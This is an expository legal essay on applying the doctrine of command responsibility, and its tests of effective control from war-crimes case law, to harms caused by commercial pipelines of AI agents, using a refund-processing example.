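# Command responsibility law and harms caused by chains of AI agents

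## AI pipelines and the basic rule of command responsibility

Command responsibility is a rule of international criminal law under which a superior can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates commit. The rule applies even if the superior neither took part nor gave an order, provided the superior knew of the crimes, or had enough warning of them, and did not do what was possible to prevent or punish them. Judges and diplomats developed the rule for armies, militias and prison camps, and most of the lawyers who have applied it to artificial intelligence write about weapons. A newer question concerns ordinary commercial software in which one AI agent divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, often from other companies. If the result harms someone, it may be hard to tell who caused the harm.

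The basic rule of command responsibility is settled law where superiors and subordinates are human, but applying it to chains of AI agents is an analogy that is not based on any treaty or statute.

### How a pipeline works

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments or changing files, as well as producing text. It works in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input, until the task is finished. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government.

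A pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which the output or instruction of one becomes the input of another. An agent called the orchestrator receives the task, divides it and delegates the parts to other agents, called subagents. Engineers can choose the subagents beforehand, or they can let the orchestrator choose them while the task is under way, from agents that may belong to other companies. Srinivasan (2026) points out that in such a case "no human chose the specific combination of agents" that did the work. An orchestrator can also create new subagents for a task, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), these often cease to exist once the task is complete.

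Every subagent needs instructions and permissions. The instructions can be free text or a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues prefer the form because a missing detail shows up as an empty field. Permissions can include access to a customer database or authority to move money up to a limit, and a subagent should generally get only some of those the orchestrator holds. The subagent then runs its own loop and may delegate in turn. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes designs with several teams of agents under one orchestrator. Once the subagents finish, the orchestrator collects their results and merges them into one answer or action.

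Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Some customer-facing systems had a router agent that passed a query to a specialist agent, usually in one handoff with all the context attached. But specialist suppliers were already selling agents as a service, and Srinivasan notes that Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol and OpenAI's Agents SDK make it technically possible for agents from different companies to work together. So the parts of a pipeline across several companies were on the market by 2026, though few systems seem to have chosen among other companies' agents at run time, and this will probably change soon.

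### The parties behind a refund

Suppose a retailer handles refunds with an AI pipeline. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The orchestrator divides the job among three subagents. One looks up the order, another checks the claim against the retailer's refund policy, and a payment subagent sends the money to the customer's card. The orchestrator then combines the results and replies to the customer.

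Four companies are involved in this transaction. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the pipeline for its own purposes. Its staff wrote the refund policy and decided how large a refund can be issued without a clerk's review. An orchestration provider built and operates the orchestrator, and its engineers decided how the software divides tasks and picks subagents. A subagent supplier, here a payments firm, provides the payment subagent and maintains both it and its connection to the banks. The developer trained the AI model on which the agents run, and its staff may never have heard of the retailer. In practice, one company may fill two of these roles, and the agents may run on models from different developers.

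The contracts between these companies matter as much as the software. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation fully controls the links between agents inside it, that contracts or platform terms can govern a link between organisations, and that a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance. The retailer might have a contract with the payments firm, or it might deal only with the orchestration provider and not know who the payments firm is until it receives an invoice.

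None of the agents is a legal person, so an orchestrator cannot owe a duty, pay damages or stand trial. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) cites the leading American restatement of agency law, which defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another "person". By that definition an AI agent is not an agent in law. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 2022 US ruling that AI systems are not "individuals" under the Patent Act. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's note, predicts that courts will ask instead whether the human or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did. Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026) reports that the dominant view also rejects criminal responsibility for AI itself, since crimes require a mental state and punishment has no meaning for software. Any duties therefore fall on the people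 and companies behind the agents, and the difficulty is deciding which ones.

### The elements of the doctrine

Command responsibility got its usual modern form from the tribunal that the United Nations set up for the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In the Čelebići case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia, the trial judges drew the elements of the doctrine from the tribunal's Statute, as Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze (2016) recount in *Command Responsibility*, a guide for criminal lawyers. There are three:

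1. A superior-subordinate relationship existed.
2. The superior knew of the subordinate's crime, whether past or imminent, or at least had reason to know of it.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

Courts decide whether a superior-subordinate relationship existed by looking for effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's wrongful conduct. Formal rank helps to prove effective control but is neither required nor enough. The superior's knowledge can be constructive, meaning that the law attributes it to them because of what they had notice of or should have found out. Necessary and reasonable measures are limited to steps within the superior's power.

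Command responsibility requires an underlying crime. If no subordinate committed a crime or was about to, even very poor supervision does not by itself make the superior guilty. Galand and colleagues start from the later and longer Rome Statute and count six requirements, because they list the underlying crime, control and causation separately.

### The treaty texts

The idea is older than the Yugoslav tribunal. The Hague Regulations of 1899 already required a lawful fighting force to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates", and the trials after the Second World War established the doctrine's broad outlines. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 did not address the subject. It entered treaty law in 1977 with their Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states. Under Article 87 of the Protocol, states must require military commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches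 by their forces and by "other persons under their control". Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach "does not absolve his superiors" from penal or disciplinary responsibility if they had the necessary knowledge and did not act (ICRC, *Article 86*, 1977).

The UN Security Council's *Statute of the International Tribunal* (1993) uses the same negative form in article 7(3), under which a subordinate's crime "does not relieve his superior of criminal responsibility". It omits the reference to disciplinary penalties. Neither text mentions effective control, a test the judges added.

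Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, is much more detailed than the earlier texts. Unlike them, it has separate rules for military commanders and for all other superiors.

| Text | Who is covered | Knowledge | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, article 86(2) | Any superior | Knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" | All feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach |
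| Yugoslav tribunal's Statute, article 7(3) | Any superior | Knew or "had reason to know" | Necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish |
| Rome Statute, article 28(a) | Military commanders and people effectively acting as such | Knew or "should have known" | All necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress, or to refer the matter to the authorities |
| Rome Statute, article 28(b) | All other superiors | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes | The same as for military commanders |

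Article 28 has two further conditions that are not in the table. The crimes must be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly, a causal link that Galand and colleagues did not find in any of the earlier texts. If the superior is a civilian, the crimes must also concern activities within that person's "effective responsibility and control".

The split between military and civilian superiors matters for any comparison with business. A retailer's operations manager is a civilian, so the closer model in the Rome Statute is article 28(b), which requires a prosecutor to show something close to wilful blindness. The phrase "should have known", often quoted as if it were the whole doctrine, appears only in the Statute's military rule. The Statute of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon and the 2006 convention on enforced disappearance later used the civilian rule on its own, though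 the convention omits the causal link. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, is less lenient towards civilians. *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a summary by the legal service of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the customary standard for commanders and other superiors alike as "knew, or had reason to know".

### How it differs from ordering a crime and from an employer's liability

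Command responsibility makes a superior liable for an omission. A superior who orders a crime is instead liable for an act, under article 7(1) of the Yugoslav tribunal's Statute and article 25(3)(b) of the Rome Statute, and neither provision depends on a failure of supervision. In an AI pipeline, a manager who deliberately sets up the software to break the law resembles the officer who gives the order. Command responsibility isn't needed to hold that manager liable, but it becomes relevant when no one asked for the harm.

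Command responsibility also differs from an employer's liability for employees, although in both cases one party answers for another's wrong. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee with great care. This vicarious liability follows from the relationship and requires no personal fault. Under command responsibility, a superior who took every necessary and reasonable measure is not guilty, even if the crime happened anyway. According to the ICRC's summary, command responsibility "is not a type of strict liability", which is liability that needs no proof of fault.

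Command responsibility also differs from vicarious liability in how it treats benefit. One common justification for vicarious liability is that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the harm it causes. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges considered a similar argument in 2008, in the case of Hadžihasanović and Kubura, two officers of the Bosnian army. Extracts in *Superior responsibility*, from the tribunal's successor body, the IRMCT, show that the trial judges had remarked that Hadžihasanović's corps chose to use a detachment of foreign fighters and so accepted full responsibility for the consequences. The appeal judges disagreed. Superiors are responsible only if they had the required knowledge of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, and gaining a military benefit from a unit does not make its members subordinates. By analogy, a retailer that saves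 money by using another company's payment subagent would not become the subagent's superior on that ground alone.

In the same judgment, the appeal judges held that a superior's sentence must reflect both the gravity of the subordinate's crime and the gravity of the superior's own failure to act. The superior is held responsible for a personal fault, but how serious that fault is depends largely on the subordinate's conduct.

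### Why the analogy attracts people

Much of the appeal of command responsibility comes from what ethicists and lawyers call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to pick out one who is responsible. Coco describes this problem for AI systems in general, which involve programmers, engineers, companies and users. Pipelines make it worse. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and system designers. Human organisations have long addressed the problem through the chain of command, which settles who bears ultimate responsibility (*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, 2026).

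The doctrine also covers commanders who are far from the crime and commanders at different levels of a hierarchy. A general can be liable for crimes in a village the general has never visited. A definition in the ICRC's online casebook counts everyone from high-level strategic leaders down to soldiers with only a few subordinates as a "commander". This breadth looks promising for cases like a refund that passes from a retailer to an orchestrator to a payment subagent, with a company at each stage that could have supervised something. Reid and colleagues draw the comparison in general terms, without discussing the legal doctrine. They write that a responsible party should be answerable for each agent, just as leaders are for their human team members.

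*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that multi-agent systems lack the structure that settles responsibility in human organisations. An orchestrator has nominal authority over a subagent but little access to its reasoning, while the subagent controls the action without the wider context. Command responsibility punishes people who neglect their duties within an existing hierarchy, and four companies that deal with each other by contract have no such hierarchy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws instead on corporate law, which assigns liability to the firm as a single entity instead of to its individual employees. That works well if one firm runs every agent, but it helps less in the refund pipeline, where the question is which firm should be liable.

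No court appears to have applied command responsibility to harm done by an AI system, in war or in commerce. Coco's analysis relies on hypothetical cases, such as one in which a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite reports that it has mistaken civilians for combatants. More ordinary legal doctrines are also largely untested on AI. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), another law-firm note, says that US courts have not directly addressed how traditional agency law applies to AI agents.

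The international courts cannot hear a dispute like the retailer's. They try only natural persons, so none of the four companies could be a defendant, and their jurisdiction covers atrocities, which excludes a wrongful refund. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The doctrine could therefore be useful for commercial pipelines only as a model for civil courts, regulators or legislators, with a harmful act (the underlying wrong) replacing the crime. Even then, someone would have to explain how software can be a subordinate.

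## Whether an AI agent can count as a subordinate

The fullest argument that software can be a subordinate comes from the law of war. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) imagine a commander who launches a cyber weapon into an enemy's network, where it selects targets without further instructions. A commander who meant it to hit civilians is guilty under the ordinary rules. But if the weapon misclassifies a civilian network as military and attacks it, the commander may have neither intended nor foreseen the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias think command responsibility can then apply, with the weapon as the subordinate. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once it was inside.

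In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) rejects nearly every step of this argument. Both articles are about weapons and offer scholars' interpretations of existing law.

### Command over a machine

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a soldier is a subordinate because of their place in an organised system of orders, training, supervision and correction, which limits the soldier's decisions without dictating each one. They place an autonomous cyber weapon in the same system, so its relationship with the commander "resembles and replicates" the soldier's, although the commander controls it by technical rather than personal means. On this view, a weapon is still a subordinate if it departs from its instructions because it processed some information differently, but not if it goes rogue and pursues a goal outside the commander's framework.

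Spadaro answers that commanders replace, withdraw and confine all their weapons, yet nobody calls other weapons subordinates. She argues that the relationship between superior and subordinate is one between individuals. Training presupposes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them where training fails, but a machine has neither common sense nor morality and punishment cannot deter it. She also draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro's point that an officer can delegate authority only to another human who can bear responsibility, and must then oversee that person.

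Spadaro has the better argument under current law. The treaties refer to "forces", "subordinates" and "other persons", terms not normally used for equipment. Having a place in the command system also does not distinguish an autonomous weapon from a guided missile. They differ in how much the weapon decides without a human, and Buchan and Tsagourias set no threshold for that. Coco agrees with Spadaro and regards AI systems as tools.

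In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend targets for human officers to approve. Commanders would have to monitor such a system much as they monitor staff, and "train" it by designing, testing and updating it properly. Discipline would fall on the system's "human counterpart", because these systems are not sentient and do not decide autonomously.

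That last concession makes the new label less useful. If the system did not make the decision, the officer who approved the target did, and that officer is a subordinate in the ordinary sense. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that analysts often spent only twenty seconds on a target and mainly checked whether the person was male. If analysts committed war crimes through such approvals, a commander who knew and did nothing could be liable under existing doctrine.

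A pipeline adds a difficulty because the payment subagent in the refund example gets its instructions from an orchestrator, which is also software, whereas a single weapon's commander is a person. Even if courts accepted AI agents as subordinates, the superior would have to be a person or company further back, such as a manager at the retailer or the orchestration provider. Distance alone would not rule this out. In the appeal of Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander, the Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) held in 2008 that effective control can run through intermediaries. Whether the superior had that control is a matter of evidence.

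### A harmful act without a guilty mind

The underlying crime that the doctrine requires usually has a mental element as well as a physical one. Under the Rome Statute, for example, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack. Buchan and Tsagourias give two ways a weapon's act could still qualify. The first is that a weapon can have the required awareness, since it can register what a target is and its code can fix in advance what will happen to that target. They prefer the second, which is that a "crime" in this doctrine need only be a prohibited harmful act, regardless of whether anyone was to blame for it.

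They offer four reasons:

1. Commanders need not know the details of a crime or who is committing it, and they must step in before it is complete. The duty to act therefore arises before anyone could establish a guilty mind.
2. Courts apply the doctrine to every form of participation by subordinates, and to incomplete crimes.
3. A commander remains liable when a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental impairment.
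4. The doctrine is about the commander's own neglect of duty, so the subordinate's guilt matters less.

The first reason rests on a confusion between when a duty arises and what a conviction requires. A commander must act on a suspicion, but a court needs proof, as the Orić case shows. According to ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008), the trial judges had sentenced Orić to two years for failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees in Srebrenica. They had identified one culpable subordinate, the head of the military police, but had not settled what made him criminally responsible. The appeal judges reversed the convictions. They had no doubt that grave crimes had occurred, but "proof that crimes have occurred is not sufficient". The prosecution also had to prove that a subordinate was criminally responsible and that Orić knew, or had reason to know,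 of that subordinate's conduct.

Buchan and Tsagourias cite a paragraph of this appeal judgment to show that a commander need not know the perpetrators' identities. In that paragraph, the court also states that the existence of culpable subordinates "must be established", however loosely they are identified. This is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that requires only a harmful act. The ruling is limited as a precedent because it applied the Yugoslav tribunal's Statute, which does not bind the International Criminal Court, and because the case did not involve machines.

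The second reason does not help much either, because someone who attempts a crime or assists in one also needs a guilty mind.

Buchan and Tsagourias compare the machine to a soldier whose unlawful killing is excused. Many legal systems distinguish an excuse from a justification, such as self-defence. A justified killing is lawful, so a superior has no crime to prevent, but an excused killing remains unlawful even though the killer escapes blame. Chantal Meloni, a scholar whom Spadaro discusses, argues that the superior can then still be liable for failing to prevent or report the killing, though not for failing to punish someone who cannot be punished. Spadaro replies to Buchan and Tsagourias that excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never form the required intent.

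The law of war binds a soldier but not a weapon. A soldier who is excused has still broken a rule, and the excuse removes the blame. If a weapon hits civilians through an error that no human intended, there may be no war crime to excuse, only an accident. This explains the difference better than rarity alone, since a soldier with a severe and permanent impairment might never form intent either. The Rome Statute does cover people who commit a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible, but it requires intent and knowledge from them, and a commander who merely supervised badly would not meet that standard.

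The remaining argument, from neglect of duty, depends on an old and unresolved dispute about what the superior is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the trial judgment in Halilović (2005), another Yugoslav tribunal case, which treated command responsibility as liability for the superior's own omission. Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges instead hold the superior responsible for the subordinates' crimes. But even the Halilović judges wrote that the commander is responsible "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates", so their reading still requires an underlying crime. Coco suggests that a truly stand-alone offence of failing to act could cover AI systems, but warns that it could require significant legal development.

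### Whether retraining counts as punishment

A superior must punish subordinates' crimes as well as prevent them. The Yugoslav tribunal's Statute refers to punishing "the perpetrators", which makes little sense for software. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the Rome Statute's broader word, "repress". In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the International Criminal Court's trial judges defined "repress" with verbs such as "subdue" and "restrain". On this basis, a commander whose weapon has committed a crime through a design flaw could comply by having the flaw patched or by withdrawing the weapon until it is safe.

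Spadaro thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of the usual aims of punishment (retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation). This seems too strong, because switching a system off does incapacitate it, and retraining that removes a fault has much the same practical result as rehabilitation. Neither measure achieves retribution or deterrence, since software does not suffer a penalty and deleting it does not make other systems more careful. These measures can therefore help prevent further harm, but they do not fulfil the separate duty to make someone answer for harm already done.

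Spadaro goes further and argues that a superior who can never punish lacks effective control, so there is no superior-subordinate relationship. This is her weakest argument, because effective control requires the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander who can shut a weapon down can prevent harm. Her other objections do not depend on this one.

In the refund example, suppose the payment subagent keeps sending money to the wrong cards. The retailer can withdraw the subagent's permission to make payments, and the payments firm can correct the software, but neither step punishes the subagent. If the retailer withholds the payments firm's fee or ends the contract, the firm has a reason to be more careful. That is closer to punishment, but it falls on the firm rather than the subagent.

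### What changes in a civil case

Several of these objections are specific to criminal law. Spadaro argues that extending the doctrine to machines would punish people for negligence or less, which violates the principle of no punishment without guilt. An order to compensate a customer is not a punishment in this sense. Many civil wrongs also do not require intent. For example, a clerk who carelessly sends a customer's refund to a stranger has wronged the customer, even without meaning to.

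In a civil analogy, the underlying wrong could be a careless act or a breach of a consumer protection rule. It would matter much less that the machine has no guilty mind and cannot be punished. But software owes no duty of care, so a misdirected refund is not strictly the subagent's wrong in civil law either.

A court or legislature could avoid this problem by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a human clerk had done it. No court or statute appears to have adopted this test for AI pipelines. It would work well for a refund sent to the wrong card or a customer's bank details disclosed to a stranger, but badly for wrongs defined by a state of mind, such as fraud, because the court would have to invent the clerk's intentions. It could also be hard to apply to things no clerk could do, such as issuing thousands of refunds in a minute.

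### Harm without a faulty agent

Harm may sometimes occur without a wrongful act by any agent. Suppose the orchestration provider's engineers set the orchestrator to resend a payment instruction if no confirmation arrives within ten minutes. The payments firm sets its subagent to flag a card after three refund requests for the same order, since repeated requests can be a sign of fraud, and to share the flag with other shops. When the bank responds slowly on a public holiday, each agent works as specified. The orchestrator sends the refund instruction three times, the payment subagent flags the customer's card, and other shops refuse the card for a week.

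Under the clerk test, there is no wrong here, because a clerk who followed either rule would have behaved properly. Buchan and Tsagourias's broader idea of a harmful act might cover the flag. But if any harmful result is enough, the requirement of an underlying wrong practically disappears, and the retailer is responsible for harm in general. Spadaro discusses a related problem with swarms, groups of weapons that operate collectively. She reports that an operator cannot control a swarm as such, and can only change how its members respond to one another or to their surroundings.

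The Orić ruling is the closest authority, though it comes from criminal law and concerned people. The trial judges had found the military police responsible, through its commanders, for what guards did to the detainees. Under the ICTY judgment, the court still had to find a culpable subordinate, despite the unit's duties and its control of the prison. By analogy, a customer who proves that the pipeline as a whole caused the blocked card has still not shown that any part of it did wrong. The customer's case is weaker than the prosecution's was, because somebody had certainly murdered the detainees, whereas it may be that no part of the pipeline did wrong.

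The customer could instead look for a wrong by the people who wrote the two rules. The Orić ruling offers a little support for this, because the judges accepted that a subordinate can be guilty of assisting a crime, or of taking part in it through intermediaries, without carrying it out personally. An engineer who set the resend rule without checking how payment services treat repeated requests may have been careless. But the engineers at each company may have seen only their own specification and made a reasonable choice. If so, there is no underlying wrong, and command responsibility does not apply.

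The legal position changes once somebody learns of the problem, as Spadaro explains for weapons. The first malfunction may not be a war crime by the operator, because the operator lacked the necessary intent, so the operator's superior is not liable either. After that, both are on notice. If the operator keeps using the weapon with the required state of mind, and the superior knows and does not intervene, the superior can be liable for the crimes that follow. In the retailer's case, an engineer who hears about the first blocked card and leaves the resend rule in place may well be at fault when another card is blocked, and a manager who tolerates this resembles the negligent superior. This reasoning does not cover the harm to the first customer, who would still need to rely on some other rule of law.

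### Three usable readings

Of the ways to use the doctrine, treating the AI agent itself as the subordinate departs furthest from existing law. For commercial pipelines, a legislature or a bold civil court would have to accept software as a subordinate and adopt something like the clerk test. Claimants could benefit considerably. A customer whose refund went to a stranger could point to the subagent's act without having to discover which employee of which supplier made the mistake. This reading does not help in the case of the blocked card unless harm alone is enough.

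Another approach is to treat the people or the company behind the agent as the subordinate. Existing law can already cover the people. Coco and Spadaro both accept that a superior can be liable when human subordinates commit crimes using AI. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal also becomes a version of this approach once anyone has to be disciplined. In a business, the superior would naturally be a manager and the subordinate the employee who configures the pipeline.

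Treating a company as a subordinate is an analogy, since international criminal law treats the relationship between superior and subordinate as one between individuals. It avoids some of the problems of treating a machine as a subordinate, however, because a company can owe duties and be punished. Spadaro notes that US law allows a corporation to be convicted for its agents' acts, with penalties such as fines or the loss of a licence, while German criminal law excludes legal entities because it requires personal blame. The harder problem is that an independent supplier may not be under the retailer's control.

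Another option is to use the doctrine only as a guide to supervisory duties, without deciding who is liable. Spadaro comes close to this position for autonomous weapons. She rejects the weapon as a subordinate but still uses the case law to work out what a superior should do: make sure operators understand the system and can switch it off, limit where and when they use it, obtain reports on what it did, and stop using it if it has gone wrong. Buchan and Tsagourias accept the weapon as a subordinate and reach a similar list. That agreement is a good reason to take the duties seriously even while the status of AI agents as subordinates remains disputed.

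This reading is the easiest to defend for AI pipelines. A regulator could write such duties into rules, companies could put them in contracts, and a civil court could consult them when deciding what reasonable care requires. They also apply to the blocked card, because a duty to test how the agents behave together applies even if no single agent is faulty. But to claim compensation for the retailer's failure, the customer would still need to rely on a statute, a contract or the law of negligence.

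## Effective control over a subagent

Supervisory duties make sense only for someone with the power to carry them out. Under command responsibility law, whether someone counts as a superior therefore depends on whether they have effective control. In the leading case, which concerned a prison camp, the judges acquitted one defendant despite his influence and convicted another although nobody could produce a letter appointing him.

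### The Čelebići prison camp

In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces took control of mainly Serb villages around Konjic in central Bosnia and held detainees in a former Yugoslav army barracks in the village of Čelebići. According to the indictment, as summarised in ICTY's *Celebici Case* (1998), the captors killed, tortured, beat and sexually assaulted detainees. Of the four defendants, the deputy commander received twenty years and a guard received fifteen for crimes they had committed themselves. The cases against the other two depended mainly on command responsibility.

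Zejnil Delalić was a prominent local man who coordinated between the military forces and the civilian authorities, and later commanded a formation of the Bosnian army called Tactical Group 1. The prosecutors argued that he had issued orders about how the prison camp was run, knew of the abuse there and did nothing. The trial judges acquitted him on every count. According to the news organisation IWPR, they found no proof, in documents or in his dealings with the staff, that he had authority over the camp, its commander or its guards.

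The prosecutors appealed, arguing that "substantial influence" over the perpetrators should be enough. The ICTY appeal judges reviewed the trials held after the Second World War and found too little support for that standard. One of those trials concerned the Roechling steelworks, where managers had tolerated the abuse of forced labourers. One director was Roechling's son-in-law, so his conviction could be read as resting on his powers of persuasion. The appeal judges thought his position as works manager mattered more, because it gave him actual power over the workers' conditions. They upheld Delalić's acquittal in 2001, although they asked only whether a reasonable court could have reached that result on the evidence.

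Zdravko Mucić, the camp's commander, argued that no document appointed him to the post. The judges looked instead at what he did. He decided which detainees to release and which to keep, arranged transfers and controlled the guards, and his deputy told detainees that he was the commander. Parts of his defence also counted against him. His lawyers said that discipline was far better when he was in the camp and that the offenders tried to hide their crimes from him, and he admitted to having "necessary disciplinary powers". The trial judges sentenced him to seven years. In ICTY's *Statement of the Trial Chamber at the Judgement Hearing* (1998), they criticised him for letting those under his authority commit terrible crimes "without taking any disciplinary action". The appeal judges accepted that he was a superior, but sent his sentence back for possible adjustment because some of his convictions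 overlapped (summarised in ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001)).

The full appeal judgment defines effective control as the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct, however that control is exercised". "Material" means that the ability must exist in practice. Control does not require a formal chain of command, but someone without a formal appointment must have powers substantially similar to those of an appointed superior. The ICTY appeal judges also endorsed the trial judges' warning against convicting people where the link of control is "absent or too remote".

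By analogy, a large retailer whose complaints the payments firm takes seriously has influence over the payment subagent, but not effective control. If the retailer's own staff can block the subagent's payments, the retailer's position is closer to Mucić's, even if the contract puts the payments firm in charge.

### What a formal title proves

Formal authority is still evidence of effective control. In the Čelebići appeal, the judges wrote that a court "may presume" that formal power brings effective control unless someone proves otherwise. The appeal judges in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008) held that this does not require a commander to prove a lack of control. Formal authority is a reasonable basis for assuming control, but if the accused disputes it, the prosecution must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt. They gave the example of Vidoje Blagojević,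 who had formal authority over every member of his brigade, though the judges in his case found that he lacked effective control over one of them, Momir Nikolić.

Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps. The dispute was about the El Mujahedin detachment, a group of foreign fighters his corps had chosen to use. The trial judges found that he had formal authority over the detachment from its official creation in August 1993. It fought in several of the corps's operations that autumn, but it refused an order to serve under one of the corps's brigades. Negotiators had to find out whether it would take part in a battle, and it sometimes left the battlefield without reporting what had happened. One brigade commander testified that its members acted independently during an operation in which his own unit had 16 dead and 78 wounded.

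In October 1993, members of the detachment abducted six civilians after being explicitly warned not to. The army threatened to attack the detachment unless it released the hostages. Members of the detachment abducted five more people and ignored an order to free them, and one of the hostages was murdered. The appeal judges concluded that Hadžihasanović did not have effective control and reversed his convictions for these crimes. The only way left to free the hostages was a full armed attack on the detachment's camp, which the judges compared to a rescue from an enemy force. They added that having to use force against subordinates does not always disprove control and may even demonstrate it.

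The trial judges had also relied on the absence of any other authority over the detachment. The appeal judges replied that effective control "cannot be established by process of elimination". Likewise, the retailer in a pipeline does not become a subagent's superior merely because the payments firm and the orchestration provider both deny controlling it. A contract clause under which the retailer "supervises" the subagent would be some evidence of control, but weak evidence if the retailer's staff could not stop a payment.

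### The Halilović acquittal

Sefer Halilović was the Bosnian army's most senior officer until June 1993, when the president appointed Rasim Delić commander. Halilović stayed on as chief of staff. That September, soldiers in the village of Grabovica killed thirteen people who were taking no part in the fighting. Halilović was leading a team sent to inspect and coordinate units in the region, and the prosecutors alleged that he commanded the whole operation there. The trial judges acquitted him, and the appeal judges upheld the acquittal in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Sefer Halilović* (2007).

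Halilović gave orders, but under Delić's authority, and in most cases where officers resisted, they complied only after Delić stepped in. After the killings, Halilović told a security officer to collect information about them. This did not prove control either, because the officer had already sent a first report to his own chief. Halilović's team could also suggest criminal proceedings, but the appeal judges accepted that this did not amount to control. They held the prosecutors to the case brought at trial, that Halilović was the operation's commander, so the judges did not decide whether he might have had control simply as the most senior officer in the area.

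The judgment also narrows the Čelebići definition. The judges observed that a police officer's ability to prevent and punish crimes in a district does not make the officer the superior of every offender there. The ability must come from a hierarchy, even an informal one, that places the superior above the perpetrator.

Many companies can stop a pipeline without directing its work. A cloud company can shut down the servers, a bank can reject a transfer and the developer can suspend the retailer's account. The Halilović ruling suggests that these companies are more like the police officer, although they might all seem to have effective control on the Čelebići definition alone. Companies that deal by contract have no chain of command, so a court that borrowed the doctrine would need a substitute, most naturally the authority to tell the subagent what to do. A company would then have effective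 control if it could both direct the subagent's work and stop it, and more than one company might qualify.

### The signs of control in Bemba

In 2016, the trial judges in the Bemba case at the International Criminal Court drew up a list of signs that a commander has effective control. The appeal judges later acquitted Bemba, mainly because of how the trial judges had assessed the measures he took. The list has ten entries:

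1. The commander's official position and actual tasks.
2. The power to issue orders, including orders to fight.
3. The ability to ensure that subordinates comply with orders.
4. The power to move units under a different command or change the command structure.
5. The power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations.
6. The authority to send forces into the fighting and withdraw them.
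7. Independent access to, and control over, the means of waging war, such as weapons and communications equipment.
8. Control over finances.
9. The capacity to represent the forces in negotiations or dealings with outsiders.
10. Standing for the movement's ideology and having a public profile.

The judges also listed signs that a commander lacks control: someone else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces do not follow the commander's orders, or the chain of command is weak or does not work properly.

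The ICTY judges treated these signs only as evidence that the accused had the power to prevent crimes, punish them or start proceedings. None of the signs is a legal requirement. A commander could have most of the powers on the list and still lack control over a particular unit.

### Control as a set of technical facts

Six of the ten signs have fairly close counterparts in a pipeline. The table below is an analogy, and no court has used these facts to decide who is a superior. The last column assumes one plausible way to set up the refund pipeline. Pinning a version, in the third row, means using the same version of the software until somebody decides to change it. Without pinning, a supplier's update can suddenly change the subagent's behaviour.

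| Sign of control in Bemba | Fact about the pipeline | How to check it | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing orders | Who writes the subagent's instructions | Instruction files and the record of changes | The payments firm writes the standing instructions; the orchestrator sends the details of each refund |
| Control over weapons and equipment | Who grants and revokes permissions | Access settings, and how quickly a change takes effect | The retailer grants access to its refund account and can withdraw it |
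| Replacing or removing members | Who can pin the subagent's version or replace it | Update records and contract terms | The payments firm updates the subagent; the orchestration provider can switch to another supplier |
| Ensuring that subordinates comply | Who sees the subagent's activity | Logs and alerts that reach a member of staff | The payments firm sees every step; the retailer sees only completed refunds |
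| Control over finances | Who sets spending limits | The limits in force, and who may raise them | The retailer sets a limit for each refund |
| Sending in and withdrawing forces | Who can halt a run | A test of the stop function during a task | The retailer can stop the whole pipeline; the payments firm can stop its subagent |

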